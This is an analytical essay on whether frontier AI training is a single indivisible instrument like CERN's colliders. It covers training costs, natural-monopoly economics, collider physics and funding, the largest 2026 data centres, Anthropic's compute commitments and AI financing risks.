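# Is frontier AI training a single indivisible scientific instrument?

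## What would make AI training a single indivisible instrument?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies train such models in large data centres, and the cost has risen steeply from one generation to the next. Particle physics also depends on very expensive machines, which governments agreed long ago to share. CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, runs one set of machines for many countries. Several proposals call for a similar joint facility for AI, often called "CERN for AI". The comparison rests on the economic claim that frontier training takes one large machine that nobody can usefully split and no single country or company will pay for. Whether the claim holds depends on how training works and on what economists mean by "indivisible".

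### How developers make a frontier model

A trained model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Each weight sets the strength of one connection in a neural network, a program that passes data through many layers of simple units. Developers train the network by running it on examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, divides AI development into stages: collecting and cleaning data, pre-training, post-training, building the model into a product, release, and later updates.

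Pre-training is the stage that gives the model its general knowledge. A language model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next one. According to the same survey, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips, the specialised processors known as GPUs and TPUs. A network called the interconnect joins the chips into a cluster so that they can work on one computation. Usually, separate groups of chips process different examples, then combine their results so that they all hold the same weights before continuing. This step is called synchronisation. It happens many thousands of times, and it is the main reason the distance between chips matters.

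A training run is one continuous computation that produces or updates a model's weights, and the final run is the one that produces the released model. A run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, or FLOP. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, gives the figures for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. The model has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 chips for 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. The run cost $5.576 million, excluding earlier research. That is $2 per chip-hour, roughly a rental price. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active weight per token, which puts the run at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

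Frontier runs are far larger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that training xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 150 times as much. That was the largest known run when the group compiled the figure. Epoch AI also estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train the model further on good examples of the desired behaviour (supervised fine-tuning), then reward it for good answers and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning). This work can be split into parts. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developers trained separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, then trained a single model to imitate them all. Post-training can also be cheap. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to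 the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) puts the cost of the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 model at about $294,000, compared with roughly $5.6 million for its base model. That ratio may not hold for newer models, because developers increasingly rely on post-training for improvements.

At release, the developer either keeps the weights and sells access, or publishes them as an open-weight model that anyone can download. A few developers publish more than the weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six models, was also released with its training data, code and logs.

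### When half a machine is worth nothing

An investment is indivisible when it is useless, or far less useful, in smaller or separate parts. The bridge is an established example in economics, and *Indivisibility, Decreasing Cost, and Excess Capacity* (Minasian, 1979) uses it as the test case. Building only half the length of a bridge gets nobody across the river, but a narrower bridge still carries some traffic. Indivisibility therefore depends largely on which dimension is reduced, since a bridge is indivisible in length but fairly divisible in width.

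A cluster for frontier training has a minimum useful size, which rises as competitors grow. A smaller cluster can do all the arithmetic of a frontier run, but the result arrives too late to be at the frontier. Epoch AI's work on the length of training runs treats time and chips as partial substitutes, since a developer who cannot extend a run can add chips or spread the run over more clusters. With half the chips, DeepSeek-V3 would have taken about 113 days instead of 57, and the weights would have been just as good. But on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips, a run the size of Grok 4's would last more than twenty years, and long before it ended, somebody with newer chips and better methods could start afresh and finish first.

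Economists have two more exact terms for this. Minimum efficient scale is the smallest output at which the average cost per unit reaches its lowest point. A cost function C is subadditive when one producer can make the whole output for less than two producers who divide it between them:

C(a + b) < C(a) + C(b)

An industry in which this holds for all the output that customers want is a natural monopoly. Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, has a small example. Suppose that opening a plant costs 1, and that running it at output q costs a further q², because crowding makes each extra unit dearer. The total cost is C(q) = 1 + q² and the average cost is 1/q + q. The average is lowest at q = 1, where it equals 2, so minimum efficient scale is 1. Dividing various amounts of output between two equal plants gives these totals:

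| Total output wanted | Cost with one plant | Cost with two equal plants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1.2 | 2.44 | 2.72 |
| 1.41 (the square root of 2) | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |

One plant is cheaper up to an output of about 1.41, and two are cheaper beyond that. The technology is the same in every row and only demand changes, so a plant that is a natural monopoly in a small market can be one of several in a large one.

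If each extra unit costs a constant amount c instead, the function becomes C(q) = F + cq, where F is the fixed cost. Average cost then keeps falling as output grows, so a single producer is always cheapest. AI looks rather like this if F is the cost of training and c the cost of answering one more question. This is why Vipra and Korinek (2023) saw a strong tendency towards natural monopoly in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*.

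Their argument is about selling answers, but the comparison with a collider is about the machine that does the training. For that machine, a and b are two clusters. If the two together can train the same model in the same time and for about the same money as one cluster of their combined size, the large cluster is not indivisible.

### Four conditions

Four things would have to be true for frontier training to be a single shared instrument, and evidence for one of them is little evidence for or against the others.

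The first condition is that the cost exceeds what any single firm or state will pay, even if some could afford it. This condition would be met if a clearly valuable cluster went unbuilt because every potential funder refused to pay the full cost. It would fail at a given size if two or three funders each built their own cluster, though it might still hold at the next size up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which many companies and most rich countries could afford. But buying a cluster costs much more than using it for a few months, and someone has to buy it before anyone can train on it.

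Another condition is that a training run must have all its chips on one site. Chips that must constantly synchronise lose time when the links between them are long or low-bandwidth, so it is reasonable to expect a run to work best on one site. To test this, we would need recorded figures for the speed, cost and quality of training a model in one building and across several. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes training across several data centres as possible but less efficient, which already rules out an absolute need for one site. If splitting a run caused a loss of only a few per cent, training would fail the condition, but if it doubled the bill, training would come close to meeting it.

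A company can train a model across data centres in three states, using its own cables and engineers and a single schedule. This would show that training doesn't need a single site, but it could still need a single owner. Independent owners would also have to trust results from machines they don't control, cope with partners who drop out, and often make do with ordinary internet connections. If such a group trained a frontier model, it would show that a single owner isn't necessary. A model a hundred times smaller would show only that the method works at that size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that distributed methods have made many AI projects less dependent on large central clusters, but this doesn't establish the same for the largest training runs.

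The last condition is that research needs the whole machine at once. The operator of a cluster with 100,000 chips can give all of them to one job or 1,000 each to a hundred jobs. If the results that matter appear only in runs that fill the cluster, and such runs take up much of its time, researchers cannot do the same science on a smaller cluster. But if small runs predict the results of large ones well, most of the science could take place elsewhere, and the large cluster is closer to a factory, needed to make the product but not to study it. Developers do rely on such predictions. For example, the *K2-Horizon* team chose its mix of pre-training data using the scores it predicted for models at full scale.

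Some of these conditions can hold without the others. If only the cost condition holds, countries would have to pool their money, but they could spend it on clusters in five cities. If training needs one place and one owner but private companies can afford it, the result would probably be a few enormous private sites.

### An indivisible machine can still be private

An indivisible instrument need not be shared. A private owner can run a bridge and charge a toll, and single firms have run most natural monopolies. Joskow writes that parts of the electricity, gas, water and telecommunications industries are still natural monopolies. He describes the usual American response, which is to let one company run the network while a public body regulates its prices and the entry of rivals.

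The case for a shared public institution also requires that nobody will build the machine alone. That can happen because it costs too much for any one builder, or because the builder cannot collect enough of the benefit. The second reason is strong in basic physics, where findings are published and there is little to sell. It is weaker in AI, where a developer can keep the weights and charge people to use the model. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites xAI's rise to the top three in a widely used ranking within 17 months of its founding as a sign that the market is open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts".

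Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, go further and deny that AI has the cost structure of a natural monopoly. They argue that a fixed cost is high or low only relative to the market, and they compare a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5, plus perhaps $5 billion for serving users, with more than $10 billion in revenue. They add that followers can match a leading model about six months later for a fraction of the cost. Part of the disagreement is over the definition of natural monopoly. If costs have the form F + cq, two firms that each train a model spend F twice, however large the market is, so costs are subadditive and meet the strict definition. Goldstein and Salib nearly concede this when they say that a second railway line is in some sense a waste, but a small one if the cost of laying track keeps halving. Their main argument is that the waste is too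 small to keep rivals out, which seems right for the models they discuss. If rivals do keep paying for their own training runs, the cost condition fails at that scale, whether or not the industry is called a natural monopoly.

A second training cluster, like a second bridge, costs about as much as the first, but a second copy of a trained model costs almost nothing. Kimi K3, a 2026 Chinese model that came close to the frontier on popular benchmarks, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a single hard drive. Korinek and Vipra call trained models "non-rivalrous", meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. CORE Econ's textbook unit *The firm and its customers* gives the similar example of films, where the studio spends heavily before the first copy exists. Running a copy of a large model still takes a server full of AI chips,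 but that is a small fraction of a training cluster.

A country that wants to use or study a frontier model therefore needs a copy, some chips and the owner's permission, but not the machine that trained it. This can weaken or strengthen the case for a shared institution, depending on whether owners can prevent copying. If they can, they have a reason to build privately, and everyone else depends on their terms. If they can't, the first builder pays for the model while others get much of the benefit, so private investors tend to hold back and the case for public funding is stronger.

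## Why does particle physics share one large machine?

A collider speeds up two beams of particles and collides them head-on. Some of each collision's energy turns into new particles, and heavier particles take more energy to make. The most powerful collider so far is CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which sends protons around a 27 km ring about 100 metres under the border between France and Switzerland. Physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012. The LHC stopped in mid-2026 for an upgrade and should restart around 2030.

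### Why two half-size rings cannot replace one

In a circular collider, magnets keep the particles on their curved path. The more momentum a particle has, the harder it is to bend, so it needs either a stronger magnetic field or a wider curve. For a particle with the electric charge of a proton, the relation is:

p = 0.3 × B × r

Here p is the momentum in GeV/c, B is the magnetic field in tesla and r is the radius of the curve in metres. A GeV is a unit of energy equal to a billion electronvolts, and for protons this fast the energy in GeV and the momentum in GeV/c are nearly equal numbers. The formula comes from two expressions for the sideways force on the particle. The magnet supplies a force of charge × speed × field, and staying on a circle takes a force of momentum × speed ÷ radius. Setting them equal cancels the speed and gives a momentum of charge × field × radius. The factor 0.3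 only converts the units.

CERN's *Beam Parameters and Definitions*, a chapter of the LHC design report, gives a field of 8.33 tesla and a bending radius of 2,804 metres:

0.3 × 8.33 × 2,804 ≈ 7,000 GeV/c

That matches the design energy of each beam, 7,000 GeV. A circle 27 km around would have a radius of about 4,240 metres, but the bending magnets fill only two-thirds of the ring. The 1,232 magnets, each 14.3 metres long, total 17.6 km, the circumference of a circle with a radius of 2,804 metres. The rest of the ring has to hold the detectors, the equipment that speeds up the beams, and other magnets.

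If CERN had built two rings of half the size with the same magnets, each would hold beams of only 3,500 GeV, so collisions would reach 7,000 GeV instead of 14,000. The two rings together could produce more collisions than one, but the energies of separate collisions can't be combined, so neither ring could ever make a particle that requires 10,000 GeV. A half-size AI cluster could still do the same training run, but it would take longer.

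Connecting the rings would not help either. A proton could leave the first ring at 3,500 GeV and enter the second, but the second ring's magnets couldn't hold it at any higher energy. CERN does use a chain of smaller accelerators to bring protons up to 450 GeV before they enter the LHC, but the last ring still has to be large enough for the final energy.

Firing one beam at a stationary target would be simpler, but most of the energy would go into carrying the debris forward. CERN's *LHC the guide* (2017) explains that the useful energy from such a collision grows only with the square root of the beam energy. An LHC proton hitting a proton at rest would make about 115 GeV available, less than 1% of the energy available in a head-on collision.

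The alternative to a larger ring is stronger magnets. CERN cools the LHC's superconducting bending magnets to 1.9 degrees above absolute zero. At 4.5 degrees they would reach only about 6 tesla, which by the formula limits beams to about 5,000 GeV. For collisions of 100,000 GeV, a long-term goal of particle physics, magnets in the LHC's tunnel would need to reach almost 60 tesla. In Scientific American's *Particle physics faces its next great decision*, a collider physicist judges this energy far beyond what foreseeable magnets could achieve in that tunnel. A breakthrough in magnets would allow a smaller ring, but the ring still couldn't be split.

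High-energy electron rings also need to be large, for another reason. Charged particles on a curved path give off synchrotron radiation, and light particles such as electrons lose much more energy this way than heavy ones. The loss per turn rises with the fourth power of the energy and is inversely proportional to the radius.

In the bridge example, energy is the length of the bridge, and the number of collisions is more like its width. Physicists need a great many collisions as well as high energy because many of the processes they look for are rare. A second full-size ring would roughly double the number of collisions, and physicists could pool the data.

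### How European countries came to share a laboratory

CERN took about five years to found. Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* reprints the main documents. The French physicist Louis de Broglie sent a message to a conference in Lausanne in 1949, and UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, passed a resolution in Florence in 1950. European governments set up a provisional council in February 1952 and agreed on a convention in July 1953. CERN was established on 29 September 1954 with 12 members, including France, West Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia.

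Seifert's informal history gives much of the credit to the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi, who was watching talented colleagues leave for better-funded American laboratories. It says the American physicist Isidor Rabi, who introduced the UNESCO resolution, also saw a shared laboratory as a way to stabilise Europe in the interest of the United States. Seifert describes the essay as close to propaganda, so its account of people's motives needs some caution, but the economic background is clear enough. The convention's first large machine was a proton accelerator of more than 10 GeV. European countries chose to share it, although a machine of that class was within the budget of one larger country, since the United States built one at Brookhaven by itself.

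CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953, amended 1971) sets out how member states share the costs. Every three years, the Council sets each state's share according to its average national income over the latest three years with available statistics. The Council can cap any one state's share. States that join late also pay towards machines already built, which removes much of the reward for waiting.

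Each member state has one vote, regardless of how much it pays. Most decisions need a simple majority, the budget needs two-thirds of the states voting, and admitting a new member requires unanimity. States that fall about two years behind on their payments lose their vote. *Cern can't brush off German objections to flagship project* (Womersley, 2024) reports that Germany, the largest contributor, paid 21% of an annual budget of about 1.4 billion Swiss francs in 2024, or almost 300 million francs.

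Large contributors still have financial power, because a state pays only for the programmes it takes part in. The other states can outvote it on a new machine, but they may then have to build it without its money. The convention also rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available.

### The Super Collider and the LHC

In the late 1980s the United States set out to build a much larger collider, the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, as a national project. Its ring was to be more than 80 km around, and its energy about three times that of the LHC. The estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to nearly $12 billion in 1993, when Congress cancelled the project during construction. The government had hoped for foreign contributions but received few.

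CERN's Council approved the LHC 14 months later, in December 1994. Some members were reluctant too, and the Council insisted on a constant budget, which at first meant building the machine in two stages. Contributions from Japan, the United States, India and other non-members then allowed CERN to build it in one. Scientific American reports that the American contribution was around half a billion dollars and that CERN shed roughly 800 permanent staff to absorb the cost.

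CERN puts the cost of building the LHC at CHF 6.51 billion, including CERN's own staff. The machine accounts for CHF 4.98 billion, CERN's share of the detectors for CHF 1.36 billion, and its share of the computing for CHF 0.17 billion. Between 2009 and 2012, the LHC cost about another CHF 1.1 billion a year.

The Super Collider was much more expensive than the LHC. It required "a completely new facility", as Europhysics News (1990) put it, whereas the LHC reused the tunnel of an earlier collider. The physicist in Scientific American, who also argues for building the LHC's successor, leaves this out and thinks the projects differed mainly in the willingness to see them through. How governments committed their money probably mattered too. Congress votes on an American project's funds each year and can end it alone, but CERN's members have treaty obligations, and no single parliament can cancel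 the machine for everyone.

The Super Collider shows that a rich country may refuse to pay the whole bill for such a machine, even after starting work. It is weak evidence that one country cannot build one, because the United States could have afforded $12 billion over a decade.

### A successor that CERN's budget cannot cover

CERN now wants to build the Future Circular Collider (FCC) in a new tunnel 91 km around and on average 200 metres deep. The first machine in the tunnel would collide electrons with their antiparticles, positrons, to measure the Higgs boson and other known particles very precisely. A proton collider could follow decades later. The first machine would cost CHF 15.3 billion, or about $19 billion, according to Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026). Spread over construction from the early 2030s to about 2045, that is more than CHF 1 billion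 a year. CERN's whole annual budget is not much larger, and it must also cover running the LHC until 2041.

CERN would save only about 15%, or CHF 2.3 billion, even if it installed two experiments instead of four, cut the power of the accelerating equipment by 40% and gave up studying the top quark, the heaviest known particle. The tunnel accounts for slightly more than a third of the total cost, and it would be useless if only half of it were built.

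In May 2026 the CERN Council voted unanimously to make the electron–positron collider its preferred next project. The Council asked the laboratory's management to look for a workable funding plan, so that it can decide by 2028 whether to build the collider (CERN, 2026).

Several billion francs must come from outside the existing budget. In December 2025, CERN announced pledges of €860 million, about 5% of the price, from the Breakthrough Prize Foundation, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, the entrepreneurs John Elkann and Xavier Niel, and others. Private donors had never before supported one of its flagship projects. The Council's president reports in *Regrouping for success* (Fountas, 2026) that the European Commission's draft budget for 2028 to 2034 includes another €3 billion. Even if all of this money arrives, three-quarters of the cost will remain.

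Germany is the most important country with doubts about the collider. Its research ministry called it "not affordable" in 2024, and in October 2026 WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* still described the country as hesitant. Other European governments also face rising defence spending and ageing populations. Physics World's *The Future Circular Collider is unduly risky* argues that worsening international relations could disrupt the funding and that CERN needs a plan B. The Council has declined to develop alternatives in parallel, although Fountas says management will compare the options on paper for members whose approval procedures require it.

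### Much of the work happens elsewhere

The LHC's ring is central, but the experiments around it belong to many institutions. The beams cross at four points, and seven experiments shared the machine during its second run, which began in 2015. Each experiment's research group is a separate organisation with its own funding, and CERN is only one of its members. The detectors cost about CHF 1.5 billion in total. CERN paid roughly a third of that in materials, and outside institutes and their governments paid most of the rest.

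A country can therefore leave one experiment without leaving CERN. The United Kingdom recently withdrew support for an upgrade of LHCb, one of the four large experiments. Times Higher Education's *Nobelists urge reversal of UKRI’s Cern funding withdrawal* (2026) reports that the Nobel laureates David Politzer and Giorgio Parisi joined the scientists condemning the decision.

Physicists also analyse the data far from Geneva. By the LHC's second run, CERN's data centre was storing more than 30 petabytes (30 million gigabytes) a year from the experiments. Tens of thousands of computers around the world share the analysis of such data through a network CERN calls the Grid. This works well because each collision is a separate event. A computer in one country can process a million collisions while a computer in another processes the next million, and neither has to wait for the other's results,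 unlike the groups of chips in a training run.

Many countries run smaller accelerators for other kinds of research. Synchrotron light sources circulate electrons to use the radiation that is a nuisance in a collider. Researchers use the X-rays to study proteins, battery materials and much else. Britain has Diamond, France has SOLEIL and Japan has SPring-8. Each of these rings is at most about 1.5 km around and serves many experiments at once. A second light source gives researchers more places to work, and most studies could use either one. Some countries still share a light source, such as the European Synchrotron in Grenoble, to get better beams than they would pay for alone. But national light sources make sense, even though they use the same basic technology as a collider.

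### How the collider fares on the four conditions

A collider needs all its parts in one place and running at once. The LHC ring has eight sectors with largely independent power supplies, and engineers installed and tested the sectors one at a time. But each proton passes through all eight sectors 11,245 times a second, and if one sector fails there is no beam. Unlike the operator of a computing cluster, who can lend an eighth of its chips to a small project, CERN cannot lend an eighth of the ring. Several experiments can use the beams at the same time, but each depends on the entire ring.

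The physics requires one operator, but ownership can be shared. One organisation has to run the ring, because all the magnets must follow the same schedule. That organisation can belong to two dozen governments, and the detectors can belong to hundreds of institutes.

Cost is the most debatable of the four. Large economies could each pay for the new collider by themselves over 15 years. Several countries have bought their own aircraft carriers, and CERN's *Cost comparisons*, from 2010, put a carrier at CHF 2.9 billion and the LHC at CHF 4.6 billion. CERN's *Think Big*, a brochure promoting the new collider, calls the laboratory's mission "beyond the capability of individual countries", which is too strong if taken literally. But a country that paid alone would bear the full cost of results that everyone else could read for free, so each has a good reason to wait for others to contribute.

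China's behaviour fits this explanation. Its physicists have designed a similar electron–positron collider, but the project is not in the government's plan for 2026 to 2030. Yifang Wang, who leads the project, told Physics Today that the Chinese community wants to join CERN's collider instead, and will propose its own again if CERN's is not approved by 2029. If China then pays for its collider alone, the cost condition will not hold for a machine of this size.

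## How large are today's training clusters, and who pays for them?

Frontier AI overtook particle physics in capital cost some time ago. By late 2026, at least three AI data centres in the United States had each cost more than $30 billion, several times as much as the Large Hadron Collider. Whether frontier AI training meets the cost condition depends on whether such sums are beyond every single funder or only most of them.

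### The largest sites

Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and other evidence. It counts buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and stand close together, usually within 10 km. One measure of size is the electrical power available to the computing equipment, in megawatts (MW). Another is computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. These were the five largest sites on 23 November 2026:

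| Site | Owner | Users | Power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | about $47 billion |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 | $39 billion |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 | $31 billion |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | about $26 billion |
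| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | about $24 billion |

SpaceXAI is the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX and the successor to xAI. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Cursor sells a coding tool. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) gives the costs of New Carlisle and Abilene. The other three costs are rough calculations based on the typical price of $38 billion for 1,000 MW in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

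Colossus 2 now leads in both power capacity, at an estimated 1,246 MW, and computing capacity, where it has led since about June. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked it second to New Carlisle, based on a June estimate of 946 MW that Epoch AI has since raised. Amazon equips its sites, including New Carlisle, with its own Trainium chips, and New Carlisle gets about 790 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, compared with almost 1,200 at Colossus 2. Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the order of the top two by power could still be wrong.

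Epoch AI found that the record computing capacity of a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. The record for power has doubled about every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing capacity grows faster because newer chips do more work per watt. Cost tends to rise with power, so if $38 billion per 1,000 MW remains typical, the cost of the record site will also double about every ten months. The largest site under construction in Epoch AI's data, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028 and would cost about $86 billion at that price.

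A data centre of this size may not be a single cluster. Some of its buildings may not be networked together, and the owner can divide the chips among many jobs or tenants, as SpaceXAI does at Colossus 2. The figures in the table are therefore upper limits on what one training run could use at each site.

### The cost of one run

A training run uses a cluster for a few months, but the cluster lasts for years. Suppose a company pays $35 billion for a site and writes the cost off evenly over five years, or 1,826 days. Each day then costs about $19 million, and a run that fills the site for 100 days costs:

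$35 billion × 100 ÷ 1,826 ≈ $1.9 billion

Epoch AI estimates that operating a typical 1,000 MW site, including power, staff and maintenance, costs $0.9 billion a year, which adds about $0.25 billion over 100 days. This brings the total to about $2.2 billion, or 6% of the price of the site.

The result depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. If newer chips make the site obsolete after three years, the write-off for the same run rises to $3.2 billion. Anthropic will pay 9% on some of the money it is borrowing for chips, and at that rate the interest on $35 billion adds another $0.9 billion over 100 days.

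A tenant would probably pay more than the owner's costs, because rent also has to cover idle periods and profit. Colossus 2, as of June 2026, closely matches the example. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts it at $35.8 billion and 1.1 million H100-equivalents. At $2 per chip-hour, the price used to calculate DeepSeek-V3's published cost, renting it for 100 days would cost about $5.3 billion. That is probably too high, since the price is from 2024 and newer chips provide the same capacity for less.

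Such a run would be much larger than any in the published estimates. Epoch AI rates the June site at 2.2 × 10²¹ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. If the developer used the more precise 16-bit format, which halves the speed, and the chips achieved 40% of their peak, the site would perform about 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, nearly eight times the estimate for Grok 4. A run the size of Grok 4's would take about 13 days and cost the owner less than $300 million.

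That agrees with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which puts the cost of a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. Goldstein and Salib's speculative figure of $1 billion for GPT-5 lies between the two cases. However, some of these figures cover only the final run, while others include the experiments before it, which can use more computing than the run itself.

A company's computing budget limits what it can spend on a single training run. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion. OpenAI used about half of its computing capacity in 2025 for research and training and the rest to serve customers. All its experiments and training runs that year therefore cost around $8 billion together, which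 is the most any single run could have cost.

The buyer of a $35 billion site must also find paying work for it on the other 1,700 days, such as running later training runs, answering customers' questions or renting it to tenants.

### Anthropic rents almost everything

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that describes a company's finances before it first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that computing was the company's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter, when revenue was $11.6 billion. But the company bought little equipment. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts its capital spending at $482 million for the first half of the year.

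Other companies own the machines Anthropic uses. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft about $45 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It also has deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Anthropic has written software that assigns work to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips across these suppliers, which makes it less dependent on any one of them.

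Rival AI companies even share a site. In the first of the deals, from May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity at Colossus and Colossus 2, and either side could end the arrangement with 90 days' notice (SpaceX prospectus, quoted in Willison 2026). SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2 when it signed.

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ because they cover different contracts and dates. Forlini's total is between $542 billion and $567 billion, while Tully counts $630 billion in seven contracts and says Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total at roughly $800 billion. The newest figure is from an amendment of 10 November, in which Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing.

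EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion falls due in the year from October 2026, and about half of the total before the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion at an annual rate. At that rate, revenue would nearly cover the first year's payments if the company had no other costs. Anthropic also had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, but the later payments depend on much more growth.

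Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that pace, it would spend about as much each year as New Carlisle cost to build. Part of the money pays for answering customers' questions rather than for training. Still, a company that owns almost no data centres can pay to use a record-size site out of its yearly spending.

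Renting is also risky for Anthropic because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its competitors. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could keep their chips for themselves in a shortage. It has started to lease chips more directly through a programme named Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the buildings and power. The lease payments come to $125.2 billion over five years, before interest.

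### Five owners within seven months of the record

Five different companies own the five largest sites, and each site has at least half the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The record capacity doubles every seven months, so a site with half that capacity is about seven months behind. Google, SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each owned the largest site at some point since August 2024.

Google is missing from the top five because it spreads its chips over many medium-size sites, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is still among the largest users of chips. Epoch AI's central estimates for December 2025, in H100-equivalents, are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

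The largest single site at that time had about 470,000 H100-equivalents. Each of the five was using more than that in total, so each could already pay for more chips than the largest site held. Lack of money therefore does not explain why they spread their chips across sites, though technical limits such as the supply of power might.

For the companies that own the chips, a frontier cluster is also a small part of a larger business. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide capital spending on AI is close to $1 trillion a year and finds that most AI computing capacity probably goes to users other than the frontier laboratories. It is less surprising that private investors are willing to build data centres when an owner who loses a frontier tenant can offer the chips to someone else, which CERN cannot do with a collider.

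### China is short of chips more than money

The largest Chinese sites in Epoch AI's data are much smaller than the largest American ones. Alibaba's Zhangbei site had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, 9% of what Colossus 2 has now. The largest American site passed that level between September 2024 and February 2025, so China's largest known sites are around two years behind. Epoch AI does not find every data centre, and Chinese companies can rent chips abroad, so the gap in the computing power they can use is probably smaller than the gap between sites.

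Chinese hardware also provides less computing power per dollar. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a site in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 MW of power and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. That is about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $32,000 at Colossus 2. At Horinger's price, a copy of today's Colossus 2 would cost more than $110 billion.

Even with the money, Huawei could not make enough chips for it soon. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of very fast memory placed beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's usable supply of this memory will be 73 times Huawei's in 2026. That ratio should fall to 11 by 2028, while Nvidia's advantage in computing capacity per gigabyte of memory should rise from nearly three times to nine times. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's output of computing capacity in 2026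 and about 100 times in 2028.

Chinese companies also have less revenue to invest. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. But pooling money would not give a group of countries access to the leading chips, and if they had to rely on Chinese chips, they would face the same shortage.

### Private funding could falter

The strongest evidence that the cost condition might yet hold is how companies are paying for data centres. For years the big technology companies could build them out of their ordinary income. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or run down their savings.

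Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects large technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. With chip makers and data centre operators included, the industry is borrowing more than the British government. The central bank puts the companies' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at over $4 trillion.

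The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes this financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Anthropic's arrangements show what "circular" means. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a plan under which the chip designer Broadcom finances the rent on Anthropic's chips, with interest added to the debt instead of paid in cash. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all investors in Anthropic as well as its suppliers, competitors and customers. If Anthropic's sales disappointed, these companies could lose rent and the value of their shares in Anthropic at the same time, just when they needed money for their own projects.

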